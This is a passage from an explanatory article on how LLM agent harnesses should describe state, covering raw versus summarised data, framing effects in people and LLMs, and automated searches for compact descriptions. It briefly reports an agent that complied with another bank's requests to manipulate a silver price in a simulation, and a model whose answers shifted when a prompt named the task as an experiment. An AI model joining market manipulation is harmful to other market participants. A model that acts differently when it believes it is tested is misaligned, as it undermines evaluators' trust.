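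A designer can also keep the raw record and let the model run calculations on it. When GPT-4 could write and run Python code, it overtook GPT-5.2 on a small numerical puzzle. The experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without code. On the puzzle about objects in a room, GPT-4o with code did worst. Running code removes arithmetic errors, but the model still has to decide which calculation fits the problem. A designer who supplies a computed quantity has already made that decision.

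### What raw data does to exploration

Later work suggests that many models need to be told to explore, however well they can calculate. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared prompts that stated only the general goal with prompts that told the model to explore. Without the explicit instruction, models often committed early to poor options. The table of averages is also still in use. The bandit prompt in *DORA Explorer* (2026) lists the number of presses and the average reward for each colored button.

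*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied agents that proposed candidates to test. The agents normally saw a list of the candidates already validated and had a statistical tool that could learn from the same results. One experiment removed the list but kept the tool, so the agents could use past results only through computed quantities.

Agents that reasoned with the list in view tended to avoid uncertain candidates and stay near the ones they had seen. Without the list, they explored about as much as Thompson sampling, and their stated intention to explore better matched the information they gained. The effect on scores was mixed and varied greatly between datasets. The paper suggests that staying near known candidates may help when the good ones are close together and hurt when the agent has to search widely.

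This complicates the argument about legibility. The agents could evidently read the raw data, since it shifted their proposals towards the examples they were shown. Whether that was a fault depended on the dataset. Computed quantities don't remove every such bias, either. A table of averages still has to name the options, and *Semantic Bandits* (2026) concludes that semantic priors, expectations that come from the meaning of words, bias how models explore.

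### Prices in the wrong order

A model may also misread the data it needs, even in a short prompt. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a case from Alpha Arena, a contest that Nof1 ran until November 2025. Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a live market. Every two or three minutes, the harness sent each model current prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news.

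Early versions of the prompt listed prices from newest to oldest and included explicit notes about the order. Several models still read the lists as oldest to newest, so they inferred the wrong state of the market. The error stopped when Nof1 reversed the lists.

In a sample prompt with the corrected order, the ten Bitcoin prices rise slightly, from 107,726.5 to 107,982.5. A model that read them backwards would process them as a small fall and might bet in the wrong direction. Reversing a list removes no information, so an ideal agent that had read the note would trade the same way with either order. Nof1 suspects that current models have a built-in expectation about how such data is formatted, which the notes failed to override.

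The post gives no error counts and does not name the models that made the mistake, so it is a developer's report rather than a controlled experiment. It also supports a narrower conclusion than "summarise the data", because the fix left every price in the prompt and changed only the order.

The same post gives an example of a model getting arithmetic wrong. A small version of Qwen 3 bought at 4,463.7 and planned to take its profit at a gain of 0.5%, which it wrote down as 4,477.47 instead of about 4,486. When it later returned to its plan, it detected the mismatch, hesitated, and held instead of selling. A harness that took only the percentage from the model and calculated the price itself would have prevented this.

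### Prices as text and as charts

Ma, Du and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knows Geometry Better than Algebra*, tried plotting prices as charts instead of listing them as text. They built a simulated stock market in which at least nine LLM agents traded three invented stocks, so that prices depended only on the agents' own bids. When the agents received prices as text, they tended to focus on individual values and neglect percentage changes and longer trends. They also gave too much weight to the latest prices, even when told in the prompt that earlier ones mattered. They described overall trends better when they received charts.

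GPT-4o then managed a portfolio in a two-month simulation with real NASDAQ stock prices. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average daily return divided by how much daily returns varied, so a higher ratio means more return relative to risk.

| What GPT-4o received | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 8.69% | 0.167 |
| Charts | 9.91% | 0.195 |
| Text and charts | 12.23% | 0.291 |

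The NASDAQ-100 index had a Sharpe ratio of 0.189 over the same period. The agent given text did slightly worse than the index, and the agent given charts did slightly better.

A chart makes the shape of a trend obvious, but nobody can read a price off it to the cent. The agent given both text and charts did best, which is a reason to print a computed or redrawn version beside the raw values instead of replacing them. The King of the Hill harness did this when it printed HIGH next to 100%.

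Two months of trading is a short test, and a gap of about one percentage point between text and charts could easily be luck. In the simulated market, GPT-4o with a daily review of its strategy returned about 34% with text and 48% with text and charts, but only one agent in each market received both, and its profits depended on what its rivals did. The charts included each agent's trading history and traded quantities, so they may not have contained exactly the same information as the text. *Agent Trading Arena* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2025), the version published that November, draws the same conclusion about charts and adds an evaluation on the CSI dataset.

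### Eighteen drivers and a shortcut

The most systematic comparison is the routing experiment by Goodyear and colleagues, which tested eight ways of describing past rounds. In each run, 18 GPT-4o agents chose routes for 40 rounds, and all received the same kind of description. The design follows a 2009 laboratory study by Rapoport and colleagues with 18 human drivers.

In the first of two road networks, drivers choose between an upper and a lower route. Each route has one road with a fixed cost of 210 and one congested road that costs 10 for every driver on it. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and everyone pays 210 + 90 = 300.

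The second network adds a free bridge between the routes, so a driver can take both congested roads and avoid both fixed costs. Even with all 18 drivers on it, a congested road costs 180, less than the fixed cost of 210. The bridge route therefore has the lowest cost for each driver whatever the others do. In equilibrium, all 18 take it, and each driver's cost is 180 + 180 = 360. Adding the bridge makes every driver worse off, a result known as Braess's paradox.

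The table shows how many of the 18 agents took the bridge route, averaged over all rounds. Regret is again the shortfall from the best route.

| Feedback and actions shown | Full chat | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's actions | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoffs, own actions | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regrets, everyone's actions | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regrets, own actions | 17.52 | 17.71 |

(In the paper's text and sample prompts, the abbreviation O means own actions and E means everyone's. Its table of abbreviations uses O differently.)

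On average, 14.82 human drivers took the bridge. With GPT-4o agents, the average ranged from far below that to almost exactly the equilibrium of 18, depending on the description. The instructions included the cost of every road, so an ideal agent would have worked out the equilibrium before the first round and taken the bridge under all eight descriptions. When fewer agents took it, some were failing to use information they already had.

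The summary, however, removed the agent's old replies and gathered the data in one place without discarding any facts about the traffic. In the sample prompts, it still lists every past round with the agent's route, its payoff or regret and, where the description includes them, everyone's choices. The full chat contains the same results, but they are scattered among the agent's earlier replies and reasoning. The summary's success is therefore a good reason to remove an agent's past deliberations, but it is little evidence about whether a harness can safely merge or drop observations.

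Goodyear and colleagues looked for an explanation in some of the agents' replies. Agents with the full chat often considered only the latest round. One agent predicted that drivers would leave the crowded upper route for the lower one, then switched to the lower route too. The researchers describe these observations as anecdotal.

Regret had a large effect for a different reason, which is that the harness did the comparison between routes for the agents. An agent that sees everyone's choices can calculate its regret from the cost formulas, yet in the summaries with everyone's actions, replacing payoffs with regrets raised the average from 10.88 to 17.36. In this network, regret is always zero on the bridge route and at least 30 on either other route, so after a few rounds the record comes close to a recommendation to take the bridge. Where agents saw only their own actions, regret also gave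 them new information about the traffic, and the summary no longer made much difference (17.52 against 17.71).

Leaving out the other drivers' choices moved play towards equilibrium in all four pairings. The omission is harmless in the network with the bridge, because the best route is the same whatever the others do. Without the bridge, the best route depends entirely on where the others go, and agents also switched routes less often when they saw only their own actions.

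Play closer to equilibrium can leave drivers worse off, however. With the bridge in place, the group's average cost is lowest, at about 298, when only two to four drivers use it. Under the description that produced play furthest from equilibrium, an average of 4.74 drivers used the bridge, which is close to that arrangement, although swings from round to round would have raised their actual costs. With summaries, each agent became better at serving its own interest, but Goodyear and colleagues report that summaries generally led to lower payoffs than full chat in this network.

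The summary's success is more straightforward in the two-route network, where the equilibrium also has the lowest average cost. With full chat, agents tended to rush together from one route to the other, and the less crowded route carried only about 15% of them. With summaries, it carried about 40%. The average cost is 340 when 15 agents take one route and 3 take the other, but about 304 when they split 11 to 7.

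A researcher might also want agents that behave like the people in the original study, but agents given regrets overshoot human behavior. On the network with the bridge, agents given a summary of their own actions and payoffs averaged 15.90, the closest to the human average of any description.

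## The case that every description is also a framing

People who favor raw state and people who favor summaries disagree about which facts to give an agent and how much to process them first. On a more skeptical view, wording matters too, and a designer influences the agent even by printing plain numbers. For example, "Health: 40 of 100" and "Damage: 60 of 100" carry the same information, but the first counts what is left and the second counts what is gone.

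An ideal agent would act the same way given either line, so the argument depends on how real decision makers behave. The best-known evidence comes from studies of people.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked university students to choose between two programs for responding to a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600 people in the United States. One group read the outcomes described in terms of lives saved, and another read them described in terms of deaths.

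| Wording | Certain program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved. Chosen by 72% | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is. Chosen by 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die. Chosen by 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die. Chosen by 78% |

The certain program leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead under either wording, and the gamble has the same result on average. Yet support for the certain program fell from 72% to 22% when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

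Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point that they treat as neutral. Describing the outcomes as lives saved sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while describing them as deaths sets it at no deaths, so every death is a loss. People also respond less to each additional unit of gain or loss, so the difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120.

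This can reverse a choice. Suppose, for example, that the felt size of a gain or loss grows with its square root, an arbitrary formula with roughly the right shape. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2, so the certain program scores higher. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths count as −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as about −16.3, so the gamble scores higher.

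Prospect theory also includes loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Loss aversion alone would not reverse people's choices in the disease problem, because it makes both options in the second wording worse by the same factor. It matters when the wording determines whether a difference counts as a loss. When shops wanted to charge more for credit card purchases, the card industry asked them to call the difference a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. Customers give up a discount more willingly than they pay a surcharge, even though they pay the same prices under either name.

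Framing may also work through salience, because a description draws attention to whatever it mentions. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists selective attention among the psychological explanations of framing. Selective attention could also contribute to the framing effect in the disease problem, where the statement that 200 people will be saved doesn't mention the other 400. An LLM may not feel losses, but it learned from text by people who do, so its choices could follow similar patterns.

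Framing can lead people to choose an option that is worse in every respect, unlike in the disease problem, where neither answer is clearly wrong. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Combined, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives the same chances of winning $10 more or losing $10 less. When the researchers showed another group of 86 people the combined odds and amounts for each pair, all of them chose the better one. A harness designer makes a similar choice when deciding whether to list an agent's investments one by one or show their combined risk.

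### Gain and loss wording in LLMs

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios in which someone considers a consequential step, such as a medical treatment, an investment or a legal claim. They set the chance of a good outcome at 20, 40, 60 or 80% and described it in gain, loss or neutral wording. For example, an "80% chance of success" became a "20% chance of not succeeding". The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

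Switching between gain and loss wording changed the answer in 32.41% of 6,644 groups, where a group is one model's answers to one scenario at one probability. The rate ranged from 21.58% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.33% for GPT-4o-mini. However, only 42 groups switched between "yes" and "no", and the other 98.1% of changes were to or from "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, followed by "yes" to "uncertain".

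How this affects an agent depends on the actions available to it. An agent that must press a button every round cannot answer "uncertain", and the experiment does not show which button it would press. But if an agent can pause, ask a person or look for more information, the difference between "uncertain" and "no" may decide whether it continues a task. The wording also mattered more when success was unlikely. On a five-point scale, loss wording raised the models' risk ratings by 0.535 when the chance of success was 20%, but only by 0.109 when it was 80%.

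Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies on three of the models, using 32 scenarios reworded in a conversational style. Without a remedy, the answer changed in 34.20% of comparisons. This fell to 6.68% when the prompt stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure in a standard form. Telling the model to identify both probabilities itself and rely on them lowered the rate only to 22.83%. Similarly, reversing the order of Nof1's price lists worked where explanatory notes had failed.

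The standard form makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily better, because a model can give the same bad advice under both wordings. Most of the scenarios had no agreed right answer to check the advice against. The standard form is also not neutral, because it contains both framings and a designer still has to put one first.

### Does reading more help?

An agent usually reads more than one sentence about its options, and the extra detail might make the wording less important. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested this with four scenarios, each written in a gain version and a loss version. The scenarios put at risk 600 people in an outbreak, a $600,000 fund, 600 pieces of municipal equipment or 600 hectares of land. In each, the safe option was certain to save a third of what was at risk, and the gamble would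 save either all of it or none.

Before choosing, a model could open some of seven information cards, which covered matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The limit was set at zero, two, three or four cards. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
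|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Chandramouli and Gernand counted a gap as small only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within ten points of zero. Just 2 of the 18 combinations with cards passed this strict test. Eight had gaps below ten points, but six of those failed because their intervals extended further. When the researchers included paraphrased versions of the original scenarios, 6 of the 18 passed.

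The smaller gaps do not prove that information protected the models from framing. Most details on the cards counted against the gamble. Under gain wording, the models already chose the safe option most of the time, so a general push towards safety would mainly affect their choices under loss wording and narrow the gap. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, much like Zhang and colleagues' standard form. In the versions with cards, the models first had to choose what to read, so the prompt's format changed along with the information.

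GPT-4o-mini shows that a longer description can even accompany a larger effect. Its gap was 36 points with two cards and 66 with four.

### Other kinds of wording

Hwang and colleagues tested framings other than gain and loss. They rewrote medical, legal, moral and personal dilemmas to emphasize a different value or time horizon, or to make the consequences more vivid, while trying to preserve the facts. Three small open-weight models changed their decisions in 28.6% of cases on average. The researchers also measured how often decisions changed after a paraphrase with no intended framing. The table averages the results across the three models.

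| What the new wording changed | Decisions changed | Decisions changed by ordinary paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Values emphasized | 41% | 20% |
| Short- or long-term consequences | 30% | 20% |
| Vividness | 13% | 15% |

Much of the headline figure therefore reflects general instability, and vivid wording had no more effect than an ordinary paraphrase. The other two kinds of wording had a larger effect, but the researchers designed each rewrite to push against the model's original choice. Some rewrites also changed more than the wording. One replaced "a post with harmful ideology" with "a contested idea raising an open debate". An LLM-based check rated the rewrites highly for preserving facts, but a reader could reasonably judge these two posts differently.

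Wording can also produce plain mistakes. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) gave six models 300 simple problems that compared two people's time, money or activities. The correct answer was always "more", "less" or "equal". Including one of these words in the prompt generally pulled wrong answers towards it. With "equal" in the prompt, a model wrongly called up to 94% of unequal problems equal, an error that was rare under neutral wording. Some prompts only asked whether one person had spent more, which adds no information, but others stated that the person often spends more, which a model might reasonably treat as a clue. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the errors, especially in free text.

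Auctions provide a counterexample. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested LLM agents in sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. The agents tended to bid too low. Describing all outcomes as gains made little difference, and describing them as losses made the underbidding worse. Explaining how bids led to payoffs helped more, which suggests that the agents' main difficulty was understanding the auction.

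### Two wordings of a vote

The largest shift comes from Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They asked 82 models how they would vote if every living person had to choose between options A and B. Anyone who chose A would survive, but those who chose B would survive only if enough others did too.

The models chose B in 4.3% of 1,640 responses under one wording and in 68.8% under the other. These percentages include refusals in the total; among responses that named an option, the figures are about 4.5% and 76.5%. All 11 model families moved in the same direction, but DeepSeek's models moved by only ten points, while Mistral's went from never choosing B to always choosing it.

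Wang and Zhang present the two wordings as logically equivalent, and the outcomes match whenever either option has a clear majority. But each prompt makes explicit something that the reader must infer from the other.

| Fact about the vote | First wording (B chosen 4.3%) | Second wording (B chosen 68.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who chooses A survives | Explicit | Reader must infer it when A wins |
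| Everyone survives if B wins | Reader must infer it | Explicit |
| B voters die if B loses | Explicit | Explicit |
| Result of an exact tie | B voters are not among those who die | Not covered |

A tie among all living people is too unlikely to matter, but the first two rows are important. The first wording makes it obvious that choosing A is safe, while the second makes it obvious that everyone can survive. A model that acted only on the explicit statements would treat these as two different problems. The result therefore combines a framing effect with a difference in which facts are easy to extract.

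Voting also differs from most cases where an agent reads a description of world state, because the best choice may depend on how other people react to the wording. Someone who wants to save others has more reason to choose B if many people are likely to choose it. If everyone reads a prompt that mentions universal survival, it may be reasonable to expect more votes for B, so even an ideal agent that cared about others might vote differently under the two wordings. In contrast, an agent's health is the same whether a harness prints "60 lost" or "40 left".

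### Do models recognize the experiment?

LLM training data includes descriptions of the disease problem and its results. A model might therefore recognize a framing experiment and give the answers it associates with human subjects, even if wording would not affect its decisions in an ordinary task.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested this with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Some prompts identified the task as a framing experiment, while others presented it as routine work. Bose also compared the textbook disease scenario with an invented one about a logistics failure. The numbers below are the share of responses that chose the certain option under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, so 1 would be a complete reversal.

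| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease problem | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Invented scenario | 0.02 | 0.79 |

When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model nearly always chose the certain option under both wordings. When the prompt named it, the model chose the certain option in the disease scenario 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording. The effect was larger in the invented scenario, which suggests the model was not just repeating memorized percentages. It may still have learned the general pattern that people gamble to avoid losses, and reproduced it when the prompt named the experiment.

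Bose could not separate this explanation from a more general reaction to being tested. One way to do so would be to give the task the name of a different experiment, but Bose has not yet run that test. The framing results also come from one model and one scenario of each kind. The result shows that naming an experiment can create an apparent framing effect, but it doesn't explain effects in studies that did not name their experiment.

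A model could still recognize a famous problem without being told its name. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by writing 240 scenarios across four fields, although a model could have recognized the general contrast between gains and losses. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) altered classic gambles so they would not match the textbook versions. Conversational models still responded to gain and loss wording, while reasoning models were largely insensitive to it. Hwang and colleagues, Shafiei and colleagues, and Wang and Zhang did not separately test for recognition.

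The possibility that models recognized a textbook problem is a more serious concern in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained after the models read cards came from the outbreak scenario, which mentioned 400 deaths. Without that scenario, their gaps with cards were no more than three points. The experiment cannot show whether the models recognized the problem or were affected by the explicit mention of deaths.

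### How much is noise?

An LLM can give different answers to the same prompt, so when its answer changes between two wordings, the wording may not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues checked this by running each prompt three times. Repeated answers to the same wording differed in 7.12% of comparisons, while answers to different wordings differed in 34.32%. After they standardized the probabilities, the rate for different wordings fell to 6.68%, close to what they would expect from repetition alone.

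Chandramouli and Gernand also ran every version 30 times at each card limit, and Ge and colleagues resampled their data to check that the division between the two types of model was not due to chance. Wang and Zhang gave each wording to each model 20 times, so the shift of more than 60 points is unlikely to be due to chance. But they used only one version of each wording, so their results don't show that other cooperative wordings would have the same effect.

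Small changes in phrasing can have large effects of their own. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, rewording the sentences moved the no-card gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A designer who tests one pair of descriptions may therefore learn little about how an agent will respond to gains and losses in general.

### Framing over a longer task

Most of these experiments tested a single decision. An agent that takes many steps receives new information after each action, which might help it correct an early mistake. An early choice could also change the situation and influence everything that follows.

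In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) studied a longer task in a simulated silver market based on a real court case. Gemma 3 12B traded for Deutsche Bank, while messages from another bank, UBS, asked it to help manipulate the price. Each episode contained about 40,000 tokens (words and word fragments) and six scored requests. Margolin varied the wording of UBS's messages and recorded whether the agent traded in the direction UBS wanted.

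The agent complied with 5% of requests under neutral wording, 10% under gain wording and 25% under loss wording, with ten episodes and 60 requests for each wording. The difference between neutral and loss wording was unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between neutral and gain wording could easily have been.

Margolin also tested messages that gave the agent personal blame for a loss or credit for a gain. Across these and the plain loss and gain messages, the agent accepted the first request 75% of the time and the second 80% of the time under the loss wordings, compared with 45% and 40% under the gain wordings. It almost never accepted the four later requests. The framing may have lost its effect, or those requests may have been harder to accept. Every episode used the same order, so the results fit either explanation.

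The messages also differed in content. At the first request, UBS claimed in the loss message that both banks would be "underwater" if the price stayed up, and promised in the gain message that both would come out ahead if the price fell. The neutral message gave no reason. Margolin's results show that a few words can influence an agent during a long task, but not how much of that influence comes from framing alone.

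### "40 left" or "60 lost"

The writer of a state description has to choose reference points even when every value is exact. The King of the Hill prompt reports health remaining and progress achieved, but it could report damage taken and progress still needed without changing the facts. The experiments on LLMs give designers good reason to test such choices, although none compared these fields in a running agent.

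For a quantity with a fixed total, the harness can print both the amount left and the amount lost, as in "health: 40 left, 60 lost". This follows the standard form that worked for Zhang and colleagues and adds only a few words. But they tested probabilities in one-off advice, so the result may not carry over to health, money or time in a longer task.

Many quantities have more than two natural reference points. Tversky and Kahneman describe a person at a racetrack who has lost $140 that day and is considering a $10 bet that could win $140. The bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10 if measured from the present, and a chance to break even or a loss of $150 if measured from the start of the day. Prospect theory predicts that people will take more risks when they measure from the start of the day, and bets on long shots are in fact most popular in the last race.

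A trading agent's reference point depends on whether its harness prints the account's current value, the change since this morning, or the change since the last trade. When Goodyear and colleagues replaced payoffs with regrets in their routing experiment, they saved the agents a calculation but also changed the reference point.

A designer who knows the task can choose a reference point that matters for the decision. If an agent needs more than 50 health to win a fight, "10 below the level needed to win" is more useful than "40 left" or "60 lost", as long as the harness updates it for each enemy. If the task has a clear score, the designer can try several versions and keep whichever gives the best results. The disease problem has no such score, and Tversky and Kahneman point out that even someone who notices the inconsistency may not know which preference to give up.

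## The case for fitting the description to the agent

Some designers would choose every description by testing it on the agent. They doubt that any general rule about raw values or summaries can replace testing, because a good description depends on what the agent can already do. In the bandit puzzles, for instance, printed averages could help GPT-3.5 but would only lengthen the prompt for GPT-5-mini.

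A program can also run such experiments automatically and try many more descriptions than a person would write by hand.

### Choosing what a robot senses

Before LLM agents were common, robotics researchers had to decide how to describe a robot's state to the program controlling it. *Observation Space Matters* (Kim and Ha, 2020) compared ways of describing a simulated robot to the neural network learning to control it. Two popular benchmark suites already described the same robots differently. For a one-legged hopper, only one suite includes a signal for whether the foot is touching the ground.

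Kim and Ha used one balancing task and three locomotion tasks, with ten training runs for each description. In the locomotion tasks, agents learned slowest on average from raw sensor readings alone (the joints' angles and speeds, plus the body's tilt and acceleration). Adding the body's height and velocity helped considerably. Ground-contact signals made little difference, although engineers consider them crucial for conventional walking controllers. Adding the hopper's horizontal position slowed its learning greatly, while adding random numbers had no noticeable effect. Kim and Ha suspect that an input does harm only if it is misleading enough to dominate early learning and irrelevant in the long run.

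Since such effects are hard to foresee, they wrote a search program. It starts with the raw sensors, adds a group of related inputs, trains a new controller, and keeps the larger set only if the score improves. It then removes unhelpful inputs with what Kim and Ha call a Dropout-Permutation test:

1. Train another controller while randomly blanking some of its inputs. This technique, called dropout, discourages the controller from relying heavily on any one input.
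2. Run the trained controller with one input replaced by random values from that input's usual range, and record the score.
3. Restore that input and repeat the step for each of the others.
4. Remove any input whose replacement left the score unchanged or raised it.

The table shows some results for the hopper when its inputs included the harmful horizontal position.

| Input replaced by random values | Score, 10% dropout | Score, 1% dropout |
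|---|---|---|
| None | 1,051 | 2,685 |
| Horizontal position | 1,451 | 983 |
| Height | 878 | 1,765 |
| Horizontal velocity | 529 | 684 |
| Vertical velocity | 315 | 457 |

With 10% dropout, scrambling the horizontal position raised the score by 38%, so the test correctly marked that input for removal. With 1% dropout, the input looked essential because that controller had come to depend on it. Testing a trained agent shows which inputs it uses, but it might have done better if trained without some of them.

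On three of the four tasks, agents learned at least as fast from the descriptions the search found as from either the raw sensors or the benchmark's own description. The search failed on a running robot called HalfCheetah, which learned best from a short list of inputs, but the search tends to keep redundant inputs.

Each of these controllers learned from scratch with its own description. For an LLM agent with fixed weights, a search can adjust only the description.

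### Choosing facts for a NetHack player

*Selective Perception* (Nottingham, Razeghi and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to an LLM playing NetHack, a dungeon game with complicated rules. A standard text version of the game lists 30 to 40 facts at each step, from the position of nearby lava to the player's charisma. The paper's method, BLINDER, picks a short list of these facts for the current task.

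BLINDER selects facts using a value function, here a small language model that estimates how useful a list of facts is for a given task. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the fact that most increases this estimate. It stops when no remaining fact would increase the estimate or when the list reaches ten facts.

To train it, one person spent less than an hour collecting 25 expert games from five tasks, which contained 148 pairs of a situation and the expert's action. The researchers gave randomly chosen lists of facts to an LLM agent, a three-billion-parameter version of flan-T5, and recorded how likely the agent was to choose the expert's action. A list therefore received a high value if it helped this particular agent act well.

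On five new tasks, this agent did at least as well with BLINDER's lists as with all the facts or with a summary written by a language model four times the size of BLINDER's. Across NetHack and a robot task, BLINDER removed 83% of the facts on average and improved performance by up to 150% over the full list. Its lists also beat those based on hand-picked keywords in three of the five NetHack tasks. Those three had several stages, and Nottingham and colleagues think BLINDER learned that different facts matter at different stages.

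The lists can look strange to a person. In one successful run, the agent had to drink a potion, cross some lava and reach a staircase. After the agent drank the potion, the list from BLINDER included only its dexterity score and how many flint stones and rocks it was carrying. The agent moved east four times, and then the stairs appeared in the description. None of those three facts indicates that the stairs were to the east, so the same list might have sent the agent the wrong way if they had been to the west.

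### A program that keeps track of the state

BLINDER selects from the facts available now and does not record earlier ones. The Python programs of Chittepu and colleagues also decide what to remember. In symbols, each program follows the rule

s_t = φ(s_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1})

where s_t is the description at step t, o_t is the latest observation and a_{t−1} is the last action. In effect, the program does the job of the estimator in the classical robot design, although it keeps definite facts instead of probabilities.

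The search looks for the program that maximizes

J(π∘φ) − λT(φ)

where J(π∘φ) is the success rate of the fixed agent π when it reads φ's descriptions, and T(φ) is the average number of input tokens per step. With λ = 0.0005, saving 100 tokens is worth as much as 5 percentage points of success. The program must also meet two conditions:

J(π∘φ) ≥ (1 − ε)J(π_full) and T(φ) < T(φ_naive)

Here π_full is the same agent with its full history, and φ_naive is the starting program, which accumulates past steps. With ε = 0.10, a program may lose up to a tenth of the full-history agent's successes.

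### How much does a description have to preserve?

Chittepu and colleagues compare three standards for a sufficient description, each with a tolerance δ:

- **Same behavior:** the agent chooses actions with nearly the same probabilities as it would with the full history. The differences, added up over all steps, come to at most δ.
- **Same performance:** the agent's success rate rises or falls by at most δ.
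- **No worse performance:** its success rate falls by at most δ, and may rise by any amount.

If B(φ) is the total difference in behavior, then

J(π_full) − J(π∘φ) ≤ |J(π_full) − J(π∘φ)| ≤ B(φ)

The first inequality holds because no number exceeds its absolute value. The second holds because an episode ends in either success or failure. If the two agents' action probabilities differ by 0.02 at some step, that step can change the chance of success by at most 2 percentage points. Adding these limits over all steps gives B(φ).

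A description that meets a stricter standard therefore meets the looser ones too. The loosest standard allows the most descriptions, so the shortest one it allows is at least as short as the shortest under either of the others. For example, a new description that makes an agent check the fridge before the cupboard, instead of after it, fails the first standard even if the agent finds the apple just as often. A description that raises success from 70% to 85% fails the second standard when δ is 10 points, even though the agent succeeds more often.

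Chittepu and colleagues use the third standard, which concerns only how well one particular agent does with a description. A search can measure this by running the agent, without first solving the task. The hierarchy of Li, Walsh and Littman instead concerns what a description preserves about the decision problem itself.

### Finding the programs

The search uses a genetic algorithm to improve a population of programs. GPT-5.6 Luna, which also acts as the agent, proposes each new program by altering one existing program or merging two. If a new program breaks either condition, the model compares runs that use the program with full-history runs, identifies what information was missing, and revises the program up to three times.

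The first program it wrote met the conditions in only 2 of 10 task families, so the other eight needed later rounds. The ten searches took 5,948 practice episodes and 17.7 million tokens. A search this long is easier to justify for a task that an agent will repeat many times.

The table shows results on new tasks from the same families. The first six families come from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and the other four from ScienceWorld, which involves simple science experiments. The success rates are averages over three runs, while the token counts come from a single run.

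| Task family | Tokens per step, full history | Tokens per step, program | Success, full history | Success, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 281 | 82 | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| Look in Light | 296 | 247 | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Clean & Place | 519 | 245 | 69.6% | 73.2% |
| Heat & Place | 555 | 172 | 77.8% | 85.2% |
| Cool & Place | 561 | 167 | 74.5% | 72.5% |
| Two Objects | 430 | 402 | 92.0% | 88.5% |
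| Lifespan | 260 | 136 | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| Forces | 394 | 412 | 63.9% | 69.4% |
| Classification | 395 | 169 | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| Genetics | 401 | 247 | 69.4% | 86.1% |

The programs cut input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and 57% in ScienceWorld. Across all 254 tasks, success was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3), so any average loss was probably less than two points.

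Results for a single family are much less certain. The full-history agent solved 42%, 92% and 58% of the 12 Forces tasks in its three runs. For the Two Objects and Forces families, the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps. Forces episodes end after 40 steps, so the agent received the same content there with or without the program.

Brevity alone does not explain the results. In another test, Chittepu and colleagues gave the agent only its most recent steps, using about as many tokens as the programs did. The programs did 10.0 points better on average, with an interval from 5.9 to 13.9.

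The savings grow in longer tasks because the full history lengthens at every step. In BabyAI, a navigation game with up to 576 steps, the program cut average input by 95%, from 3,967 tokens to 218. The program tracks the agent's position by counting turns and successful moves, and records the target's last observed location.

### What one program throws away

In Cool & Place, the agent has to find an object, cool it and put it somewhere. The learned program has 358 lines, but its main logic looks roughly like this:

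```
if the agent is holding the target:
    if it still needs cooling:       phase = "transform"
    otherwise:                       phase = "place"
else if the target's place is known: phase = "acquire"
otherwise:                           phase = "search"
```

if the agent has picked up the target:
    delete the searched places and the candidate objects
```

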